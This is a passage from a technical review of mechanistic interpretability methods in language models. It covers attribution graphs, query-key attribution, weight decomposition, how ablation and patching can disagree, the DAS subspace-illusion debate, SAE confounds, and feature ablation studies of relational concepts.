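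The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually easy to build. Evidence from real models is more tentative. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the attribution in graphs built with cross-layer transcoders came from features in the first two layers, while ordinary transcoders spread it fairly evenly across layers. But the two sets of transcoders came from different developers, so other differences in training could contribute to this result. The risk of a missing step is greatest for a relation that the model calculates in steps, since the missing step could be the relation itself. Experimenters can check an edge by ablating the earlier feature in the original model and seeing whether later features change as expected from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that such tests generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

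### Query-key attribution

Frozen attention remains the largest gap in these graphs. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fill part of it by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They also use the value formula to calculate each head's contribution to each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they place an SAE at every layer. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to one edge, but a chain of heads in successive layers cannot. The drawback is that they lose the transcoder's simple formula for MLPs.

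One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and another whether it is red. Features at "banana" contributed to the features behind the answer both times, but through different heads. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched the fruit, and another set when it did not. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Whether the two words match therefore seems to depend on the product of a query feature and a key feature, so a search for a "match" feature at either word could be looking at a point before the model has compared them.

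In another test, the model had to give the opposite of "petit" in French. "Opposite" features in the queries helped direct the heads that turned "small" into "large". Suppressing those features led the model to predict synonyms of "petit" instead.

Other heads can also compensate for changes to attention. When a text mentioned Aunt Sally and later reached "Aunt" again, the model predicted "Sally" because some heads attended to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues stopped this by suppressing the relevant key feature in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to suppress it in fewer than half as many. Freezing attention therefore helps control for compensation, but freezing it in the heads under study hides the query-key route.

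The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, which depend on how each token's score compares with the others. A feature that raises every token's score equally changes no weights, and a token can gain attention because other tokens' scores fell. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* avoids SAEs by looking directly for small subspaces where queries and keys match, and finds some for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together.

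### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights, so it needs neither an SAE nor a transcoder. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each part of the sum reads one direction, v꜀, and writes one direction, u꜀. The leftover matrix Δ holds whatever the parts miss. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token. Training then requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the unnecessary parts is removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

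In the A and C example, if one part of the weights supplied A and another supplied C, this requirement would prevent the method from labelling both unnecessary, because removing them together would change M. But the method could label only one of them necessary, and training favours as few necessary parts as possible. The method should therefore find at least one of two redundant carriers, but training does not reward finding both.

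Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 parts in total and an average of 205 at each token. Making more parts available did not increase the number used, so the method seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects SAEs and transcoders. Many of the attention parts spanned several heads. Query and key parts combine in pairs, as features do in query-key attribution, so one layer with 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use had 720 pairs to examine.

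The decomposition does not yet meet its own requirement. When the researchers kept only the parts with any estimated importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about where it had been 12% of the way through training. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary parts produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 320-step search raised it to 40. The model therefore needs some combinations of parts labelled unnecessary, and testing the parts one at a time would not reliably identify those combinations.

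## Checking results when ablation and patching disagree

Patching a feature sometimes flips the model's answer even though ablating the same feature barely changes it. Self-repair, in which other components respond to the loss of the ablated one, can cause this. The results can also differ without self-repair, because the two interventions measure different quantities.

### Contrast and level

Suppose prompt A calls for the answer "left" and prompt B for "right". The score is the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right", and it equals a constant plus the contributions of several carriers. A carrier has strength a(A) on one prompt and a(B) on the other, and each unit of strength adds w to the score. On prompt B,

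effect of patching in the value from A = w · (a(A) − a(B))

effect of setting the carrier to zero = −w · a(B)

Patching measures how much a carrier differs between two prompts, while ablation measures its level on one of them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that neither effect limits the size of the other. It also constructs cases, for every number of carriers from two up, in which patching any single carrier flips the answer but ablating any single carrier does not.

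In the construction with three carriers, each carrier has w = 1 and a strength of 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B. The constant is 0.5, so the score is 3.5 on A and −1.0 on B.

| Change to the run on prompt B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | Right |
| Patch any one carrier | 0.5 | Left |
| Ablate any one carrier | −0.5 | Right |
| Ablate any two | 0.0 | Tie |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | Left |

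Ablating all three carriers raises the score by 1.5, exactly three times the effect of ablating one. The interaction between them is therefore zero, which counts against Khemais's explanation that redundancy causes this pattern. The two interventions seem to contradict each other only if the experimenter records the answer and ignores the score.

The opposite disagreement, where ablation finds a carrier that patching misses, is just as easy to produce. If a carrier has a strength of −2 on both prompts, patching it leaves the score unchanged, but ablating it raises the score by 2. A feature that responds to any spatial relation would behave this way on prompts that differ only in "left" and "right", and both results would be correct.

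These formulas assume that the carriers' contributions are additive. Khemais checked them on small transformers trained for an artificial task, using 39 sets of ablated carriers. The predictions became less accurate as the measured interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

A gap between the two interventions also appears in a pretrained model. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, studied IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each of five pairs of names, he searched for up to six heads or MLPs that, when patched together, moved the score on one prompt towards the score on the other. He then zeroed the same components and compared the sizes of the two effects.

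| Names | Share of the score restored by patching | Gap between patching and ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 |

The ablation and patching effects differed in all five cases, so neither could have substituted for the other. But this doesn't test the theorem's claim about single carriers, because Khemais patched and ablated whole groups. He had also selected the components for their patching effect, and the theory doesn't predict a gap of any particular size. He calls the wider set of results mixed.

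He had also planned to use relational prompts. Qwen answered both prompts correctly by a clear margin in only two of the five pairs about who left first, and in none of the five pairs about which number was larger.

### A patched direction can use an inactive route

Patching can also make a place look more important than it is, especially when the experimenter trains a direction to patch. The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS). It looks for a direction v of length 1 such that the following patch gives the answer that fits the other prompt:

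h′ = h + ((h* − h) · v) v

Here h is the original activation and h* is the activation on the other prompt.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how such a patch can succeed through a route that is normally inactive. The network turns an input x into three hidden units, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ has no effect on the output, although it varies with the input, and h₂ affects the output but is always 0. The table shows the result of patching values from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1.

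| What changes | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal transfers some of the variation in h₁ to h₂, where it affects the output. Completely replacing both units has no effect, so patching the diagonal changes the output only because it leaves the perpendicular direction in the plane of h₁ and h₂ unchanged.

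Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that determines which of the two name positions the name movers attend to. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. This MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations don't affect its output. They then patched only the part of each direction that affects later computation, which for the residual stream meant the part that affects the name movers' queries. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference.

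| Place | Whole activation patched | Learned direction patched | Readable part patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that does not itself affect the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP did not reproduce the effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, and that direction can't reflect anything the MLP had learned. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and the S-inhibition heads write to it, as expected of a direction that really carries the information. The test prompts used new names and templates, so overfitting to the training prompts probably doesn't explain the results.

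### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation may include some of that variation. In their view, a patch that uses this variation reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

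They point out that h₃, the true carrier in the tiny network, also fails the test. The readable part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. The test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network because there is only one output, which makes the readable part of every direction a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling that part, h₃ keeps 20% of its effect and the diagonal keeps 40%. After rescaling it to length 1, both keep their full effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden units swaps their roles.

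The dispute over GPT-2 small is partly about how to interpret a modest effect. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They warn that the logit difference can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That happens when the two names are nearly tied, but GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Several effects of that size could together change the answer.

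Their objection to a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is stronger. Makelov's team trained directions to change facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and tested each one on the single pair of facts used to train it. A direction that only forces one particular answer would pass that test.

Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about whether the model represents a concept at a place where the concept's effects normally cancel. The most direct evidence would be an ordinary prompt that activates the same route without a patch. If such prompts exist, the route is part of how the model works. Otherwise, the effect is an artifact of patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) lists this as an open question.

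They also propose a test that can be run now, which is to patch the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews. Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 10% of the effect of switching to the other review, but patching a DAS direction there produced 86%. With attention frozen, the DAS effect dropped to 9%.

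Across 18,221 locations in six models, freezing attention removed 58% of the amount by which DAS's effect exceeded that of whole-activation patching, but only 10% of the whole-activation effect itself. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the DAS direction to match the whole activation's effect, so much of it came from a training objective that rewards larger effects.

This comparison can't settle every case. The diagonal in the tiny network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small has a larger effect than the whole activation, although the other evidence for it is good. An experimenter also needs to find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

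A related effect may explain the 2023 finding by Hase and others that the layer where causal tracing (a form of activation patching) locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. Makelov and colleagues showed that a common type of edit to an MLP's output weights is often close to an intervention on one direction of its hidden activations. When they removed the part of that direction that does not affect the MLP's output, the intervention almost never produced the new fact. An edit can thus create a route in a layer that did not previously supply the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

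### Damage unrelated to the concept

Joint ablation can also mislead by harming the model in general. One cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. An SAE can reconstruct that direction by adding several features that each point mostly in other directions, as long as their components in those other directions cancel.

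Suppose the activation is (14, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. An SAE could use the features (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with strength 25, which contribute (7, 24) and (7, −24). Subtracting the first contribution leaves (7, −24). The activation has lost 7 units along the dominant direction and now has a component of size 24 along the second, where it had none.

For each of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part parallel to the dominant direction, then only the perpendicular part. Removing the perpendicular part alone reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage in four models. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from upsetting the balance between features rather than from losing the dominant signal.

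Features like these rank high in any list ordered by damage, so a joint ablation of the top features will probably include many of them. In the example, removing both features restores the balance in the second coordinate but deletes the whole dominant signal. A cumulative curve could therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the concept.

The same features are often specific to one training run. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The problem was much smaller in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which many feature experiments use. In those models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match. Delisle and Tan recommend subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share of matches in the affected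 models to 73–99.5%. Experimenters using an existing SAE can exclude features aligned with that direction from the ranking.

Even without massive activations, a large enough change at a sensitive place will do damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, control for this in image classifiers. They calculate the change that mean ablation would make, shuffle its coordinates, and add the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and is added at the same place, but it no longer matches what the component computed.

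In DeiT-Small, an image transformer, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than shuffled ones. In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with another type of layer, the average difference was close to zero. In that model, ablating one block mostly measured how sensitive the block's position was.

The shuffling control also matters for interactions. Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations, far more than shuffled changes did. But for neighbouring pairs of blocks, shuffled changes that still lined up with each other reproduced most of the extra damage. A positive interaction between two components can therefore arise partly from the combined size of the change. The same control would work for a feature group if we added up the vectors to be subtracted, shuffled the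 coordinates of the total, and subtracted the shuffled total instead.

### Different circuits with the same function

A location can pass careful tests without being the only correct answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied ACDC, the automated edge search, to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the task, a model copies the word that followed an earlier sequence. The experiment varied how common the words were and ran each search three times with different prompts, giving 75 circuits.

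In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits found with words of the same frequency shared only 39% of the edges that appeared in either, and two found with words of different frequencies shared 37%. Yet in the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits left accuracy at 0.44% or less. Different sets of edges can therefore all pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity.

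This is possible because the circuits have important edges in common. The edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Edges found for only one group helped the other groups 81 to 97% as much as they helped that group, so they don't seem to be specialised. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same procedure detected the difference.

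The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits found with rarer words were larger, which probably explains the gap. The study did not test whether individual features or token positions are specialised.

"The concept is located here" may mean that these parts are enough, or that no other parts could replace them. A single circuit search supports only the first claim. Repeating the search shows which edges recur and which are replaceable. It is also important to test the selected edges alone, because keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

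### Checks for a reported location

The order below puts the simplest checks first, since a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Repeat the test on held-out prompts, with words and templates that played no part in choosing the features or training the direction. This catches features that ranked highly by luck and directions that only force one answer.
2. Compare the effect with matched controls. Use features of similar frequency and strength, and a shuffled change of the same size at the same place. This catches general damage. For a learned direction, also patch the whole activation, which can expose an effect that comes from the training objective.
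3. Patch in both directions between the two prompts. Replacing values alone can miss carriers that substitute for one another, and restoring them alone can miss carriers that only work together.
4. Use a second replacement value. This catches harm caused by the inserted value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, resampled values gave edges a small advantage on the word frequencies they came from, but the advantage was no longer significant with zero or mean ablation.
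5. Repeat the feature selection and ablation with a second dictionary, ideally an SAE that differs only in its random seed. This catches results that depend on how one SAE happened to divide the activation. Compare the effects of whole feature groups too, since single features often have no counterpart.
6. Run the same ablation on an unrelated task that the model does well. This catches parts that the model needs for many purposes.

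## Relational concepts: what feature ablation has shown

Most of the experiments described so far removed features for single words, names or tasks. Only a few studies have removed features for relations. Ablating more than 250 features at once left much of the "is a kind of" signal in one model, whereas removing a single direction made another model clearly worse at judging whether one object was above another. These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies differed in what they removed and what they measured.

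### Four word relations in three models

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied pairs of words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Some pairs were synonyms (happy, joyful) and others antonyms (happy, sad). In hypernym pairs the second word is more general (dog, animal), and in hyponym pairs it is more specific (dog, beagle). They used 1,000 pairs for each relation and 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into three neutral sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal". They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and trained a linear probe to classify the pair.

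The probe on Llama identified 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms at its best layer for each relation. Averaging over tokens discards word order unless the individual vectors encode it, so the probe's success with hypernyms and hyponyms suggests that they do. Diera and Scherp tested this by swapping the two words in each pair, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernyms and from 89% to 65% for hyponyms. They see this as a bias in favour of hypernymy, but a reversed hyponym pair is a hypernym pair, so it isn't obvious whether the larger fall shows a weakness with hyponyms or with hypernyms.

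For the interventions, they ranked SAE features by the absolute size of their weights in the probe and selected the top 256 for each relation in Llama, or 296 in the smaller models. This is just under 1% of each SAE's 32,768 features. They then did two things with each set:

- Injection put the features for a relation into unrelated pairs. The flip-rate gain is the rise in the share of these pairs that the probe assigns to that relation when it has to choose one of the four.
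- Ablation set the features to zero in pairs that do have the relation. The drop rate is the share of pairs that the probe classified correctly before ablation and incorrectly afterwards.

They also measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the relation minus its highest score for any of the other three relations. The table shows the results for Llama, with margins in standardised units.

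| Relation | Margin after injection | Flip-rate gain | Margin after ablation | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | +2.14 | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.24 |
| Antonymy | +1.88 | 0.79 | −0.49 | 0.62 |
| Hypernymy | +3.07 | 0.69 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Hyponymy | +2.97 | 0.75 | −0.94 | 0.41 |

The effects were much smaller in the other models. Flip-rate gains were at most 0.09 in GPT-2 small and 0.25 in Pythia-70M. Random sets had less than 10% of the effect of the chosen sets, but this is a weak control because Diera and Scherp matched the random sets to the chosen ones only in size.

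### Does Llama encode hypernymy redundantly?

In Llama, injecting the features chosen for hypernymy had a large effect, but ablating them had a small one. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features, and that hyponymy relies on a compact set that ablation can disrupt. Redundancy could explain the hypernymy results, but so could several other things.

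The drop rate was slightly lower for hypernymy (0.35) than for hyponymy (0.41). A drop rate can't exceed the share of pairs that the probe initially classified correctly, which was probably lower for hypernymy. Dividing each drop rate by the probe accuracy given above yields 47% for hypernymy and 49% for hyponymy. This correction is rough, because those accuracies come from a probe on the full activations, not on the SAE features. The wording of the sentence made a bigger difference than the relation did. When Diera and Scherp changed it to "A occurs with B", the average drop rate across the four relations rose from 0.40 to 0.56.

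The margins support their reading better, since ablation reduced the margin five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy. But the margin also depends on the closest rival's score. Suppose one feature responds to any "kind of" relation in either direction and adds 2.0 to the hypernymy score and 1.8 to the hyponymy score. If hyponymy is the closest rival, ablating this feature lowers the hypernymy score by 2.0 but the margin by only 0.2. A small change in the margin could therefore mean that the two relations share features.

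A more basic problem is that a linear probe can't reveal substitution between features. Its score for a relation is

score = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ + constant

so removing feature i always lowers the score by wᵢfᵢ, whatever else is missing. The interaction between any two features is zero by construction. The probe also reads the edited features directly, so no later layer has a chance to compensate. Interactions can enter only when the probe's scores are compared, to find the closest rival or the winning relation. The data are compatible with a weaker claim, that much of the hypernymy score comes from features outside the chosen 256. A cumulative ablation curve that continued well beyond 256 features would test that directly.

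The gap between injection and ablation also doesn't require redundancy. Diera and Scherp point out that, for a linear probe, keeping only the top features changes the score by the same amount as removing only those features. The gap must therefore come from the examples they used. As in Khemais's comparison of patching and ablation, injection depends on how much the features differ between two inputs, whereas ablation depends on their level on one input.

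Suppose the hypernymy score is f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of two features. The strengths are 2 and 1 on a hypernym pair, which gives a score of 1, and 1 and 3 on an unrelated pair, which gives −2. Injecting the hypernym pair's strengths into the unrelated pair raises its score by 3, but ablating both features on the hypernym pair, by setting them to zero, lowers its score by only 1. Injection has three times the effect of ablation even though neither feature duplicates the other. The real sets could easily contain features like f₂, which count against the relation, because the ranking ignored the sign of the weights.

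The choice of features was also somewhat circular, because Diera and Scherp used the same probe to select features and to measure the effect of removing them. Removing features with large weights in a probe is bound to change that probe's output, but those features may matter much less to the model, as Tiwari and colleagues found with deceptive answers. Diera and Scherp limit their claims to the probe and make none about the words the model would predict. They also did not ablate features one at a time or trace any paths.

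Even if the model's answers did show redundancy, it might depend on the SAE. When Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features in Gemma-3-1B, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value for 91% of features from one SAE family but 68% from another. That share was highest with their SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, which have the same number of features as the ones Diera and Scherp used. Features for single tokens may behave differently from features for relations, but the hypernymy test would be worth repeating with a different kind of SAE.

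### Feature groups for countries, words and verbs

Deng and colleagues measured the model's own answers. They used their co-activation method to find feature groups in Gemma-2-2B for three kinds of task, all of which the model performs perfectly:

- name the capital, currency or language of ten countries
- translate eleven words into Spanish, French or German
- give a synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter for eight verbs

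Ablating a group could remove either the country or the relation from a question and leave the other intact. When asked for the capital of China, the model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After Deng and colleagues ablated the China group, the most likely answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so the model was still naming capitals. When they ablated the "capital" group instead, the most likely answers included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", each with a probability below 7%. These examples illustrate what the groups do but aren't an independent test, because the researchers chose the groups for country facts partly by looking for changes like these.

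The main test ablated the group of features for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified the features of a different group to a set fraction of their maximum strength. A trial succeeded if the model answered the altered question, for example by giving Nigeria's capital when asked for China's. The test questions used different wording from the prompts that had produced the groups.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
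|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

When the test on country facts used only one feature per concept or relation, the one whose ablation changed the output most, the success rates fell to 83% for a new concept, 83% for a new relation and 75% for both. Whole groups had succeeded in 90 to 96% of cases. They did about as well in the larger Gemma-2-9B, with 93%, 97% and 92% respectively.

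This shows that groups are better for steering, but it doesn't measure how much more a joint ablation removes than a single one. Raising a whole group also adds more to the residual stream than raising one feature to the same fraction of its maximum, which may explain part of the advantage. Success depends heavily on steering strength. On country facts, steering to a new relation succeeded 17% of the time at 5% of maximum strength, 93% at 40% and 63% at full strength. Deng and colleagues reported results from the best setting for each task, so their success rates are somewhat optimistic.

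The ablations also removed the SAE's error at each layer, which could have damaged the model more generally, but such damage doesn't seem to explain the results for countries. Ablating the country-fact groups left accuracy at 100% on verbs, 93% on translation and 100% on country facts other than the ablated ones.

For the verb relations, steering to the first letter worked 81% of the time and steering to the capitalised form 31%, but steering to a synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. When the researchers changed the verb at the same time, the success rate was 2% for synonyms and still zero for the other two. They suggest that attention heads represent these relations better than SAE features do, and cite earlier work on antonyms and past tense. Consistent with this, when they changed only the verb, the model gave the antonym of the new verb 45% of the time and its past tense 61% of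 the time. The model was evidently still applying these relations, even though steering with the groups chosen for them could not produce them.

But the failure doesn't show that attention heads are responsible. The verb groups were poor tools in general, since ablating them lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation. Many of the failed trials produced irrelevant text or nonsense. The method also leaves out very common features, which could well include one for the past tense.

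Another possible reason is that a feature for "opposite" has no fixed word to promote. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many different contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Features for operations such as copying a word from the prompt mostly changed different tokens in different contexts. Features for the country a city belongs to had more regular effects, though usually along several directions. An amplified "capital" feature can raise the scores of all capitals, whereas an "opposite" feature would have to work together with the particular verb. Ablations of such a feature should therefore measure the effect on each prompt's own right answer, since the effects on any one fixed token could average out to nothing.

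Deng and colleagues also tried a task closer to "is a kind of", asking Gemma-2-2B to name the class, order and family of 26 animals. The model made too many mistakes for steering to work. Even so, the group of features they found when asking about an animal's class was generally part of the group for its order, which in turn was part of the group for its family. More specific categories thus seem to add features to those for the general ones. If so, ablating the features for a general category would also remove part of the group for a specific one.

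### Removing one direction for a spatial relation

Some relations depend heavily on a single direction. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, which combines an image encoder with Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about pictures. They adapted existing Llama SAEs to this model and looked for features that were active when it processed images and whose directions had changed a lot.

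They selected the features among these that were active more often on questions about position than on general ones. They then replaced the questions with neutral requests such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and discarded any feature that stopped activating. This helps exclude features that only detect a word like "left" in the question.

Ablating a feature meant projecting its direction out of the residual stream at the text tokens and leaving the image tokens unchanged. Each ablation was tested on questions about the relation the feature seemed to represent, taken from the Visual Spatial Reasoning dataset, and on general yes-or-no questions about images. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

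| Relation | Layer | Matching spatial questions | General questions | Spatial questions, random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 7 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | 11 | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | 9 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| At the right side of | 14 | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Left of | 12 | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Beside | 18 | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

These effects are large for one direction in one layer, and they are effects on the model's answers, not on a probe. The model is built on Llama-3.1-8B, and the SAEs are adapted from the family whose single-token features looked so redundant in Cho and colleagues' test. Removing one feature can therefore have a large effect even with this base model and type of SAE.

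Some choices in the experiment probably made the effects larger. The test questions came from the examples on which each feature was most active, so the average effect over all questions about "above" could be smaller. If several features for "above" overlap, projecting out one direction acts as a partial joint ablation, so subtracting a single feature might do less damage.

Some of the test sets were also small. Only 94 questions were about "across from", so a fall of 12.8 points is 12 questions. The loss of less than one point on general questions rules out broad damage, but most of those questions probably don't involve position. Removing the "above" direction and testing the model on "below" would be more informative.

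A fuller list in the same paper has 11 features, including three for "above" and "on top of" in layers 10, 11 and 12. Removing each of these three on its own lowered accuracy by 7.9, 7.7 and 6.4 points on sets of 846 questions. Naghashyar and colleagues did not remove all three together. A joint loss near 8 points would suggest that the features lie on a single path, a loss near 22, the sum of the three, would suggest that they contribute separately, and a larger loss would suggest that they can substitute for one another. Logit differences would be a safer guide here than accuracy.

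### Which heads activate the spatial features

Naghashyar and colleagues then asked which attention heads activate these features. They compared the normal run with one in which every image token had the same average embedding, which removes the image's content. They used gradients to estimate how much the resulting change in each head's queries and keys would alter the activation along the feature's direction. They calculated this estimate with gradients from each run and looked for heads that scored highly both times.

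A few heads repeatedly ranked high. Both versions placed heads 13.1 and 13.18 among the top three for an "in front of" feature in layer 15 and for an "at the back of" feature in layer 20. On questions about "on top of", head 13.1 attended to the relevant objects in the image, while low-ranked heads did not.

This pattern can't hold for every spatial feature, because the "above" feature with the largest ablation effect is in layer 7, and heads in layer 13 come too late to influence it. For that feature, both versions picked out head 5.17. Different relations, or different stages in processing one relation, may therefore depend on different heads.

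The scores are also only gradient estimates, which the researchers did not check by ablating the heads. Removing everything specific from the image also favours any head that carries visual information, whether or not that information concerns position. Swapping the positions of two objects would give a more precise contrast. The heads are good candidates for path patching, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the spatial features depend on them.

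### Relations without a shared feature

All these experiments assume that a relation corresponds to some feature or group of features that an experimenter can remove. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau et al., November 2026) suggests that this may not always be true. The paper examines how Gemma-2-2B represents states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", and temperatures in degrees. For each concept, the study took the average activation on texts that express it and subtracted the average on similar texts that don't.

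If a shared feature linked "boiling water" to "100 °C", it should be active for both. Cowley and colleagues used an SAE for layer 10 to list the 20 features that best distinguished each concept, and these two lists did not overlap. The average overlap (shared features divided by all the features on either list) was 0.016 across all matching pairs, compared with 0.012 for non-matching pairs. Most of the water words shared a feature with their temperatures, but it was a general one. Ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet all shared a feature for winter weather and clothing with their temperatures, and six of the seven phrases such as "icy water" shared one for temperature measurements. The texts about temperatures stated bare readings, so features for digits and units may have taken up much of those lists and displaced weaker shared features.

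The two sets of concepts are more clearly alike in their arrangement. Cowley and colleagues define a "move" as the difference between two concepts of the same kind, such as going from icy to boiling water. The corresponding move for temperatures is from 1 °C to 100 °C.

For example, suppose two water moves are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and the corresponding temperature moves are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each water move is perpendicular to its temperature counterpart, but the two water moves are 45 degrees apart, and so are the two temperature moves. A later part of the model could use this shared angle to compare the two sets.

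The real moves showed a weaker version of this pattern. The average cosine between a water move and its temperature counterpart was only 0.07, but the similarities among the water moves correlated with the similarities among the temperature moves, with a rank correlation of 0.62. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of words and temperatures, the correlation averaged 0.31 and was below 0.41 in 95% of shuffles. The result also held in two models with 32 billion parameters.

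They found similar matches for two common metaphors, arguments as war and importance as size. The evidence for a third, ideas as food, depended on a few weak vectors. Only two of ten pairs of professions matched. They suggest the professions may be too similar to one another for the method to isolate the shared roles.

If the model relies on such a match, there may be no feature to ablate that links each state of water to its temperature. Removing the features for "boiling water" would damage the concept, so a wrong answer afterwards wouldn't show where the relation was. Cowley and colleagues have not shown that the model uses the match, and they expect that showing this would require evidence about circuits. They cite one case from earlier work in which attention heads align two distant sets of representations before comparing them.

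## Relational concepts: tracing heads and paths, with a test plan

If a relation has no feature of its own, an experimenter can't locate it by ablating features. Deng and colleagues suspected that this was why they couldn't steer a model towards antonyms, and suggested that attention heads handle such relations instead. To check this, an experimenter can start from the components that produce the answer and trace their inputs back to the words. Researchers have used this method to study how models compare numbers, recall facts and continue abstract patterns.

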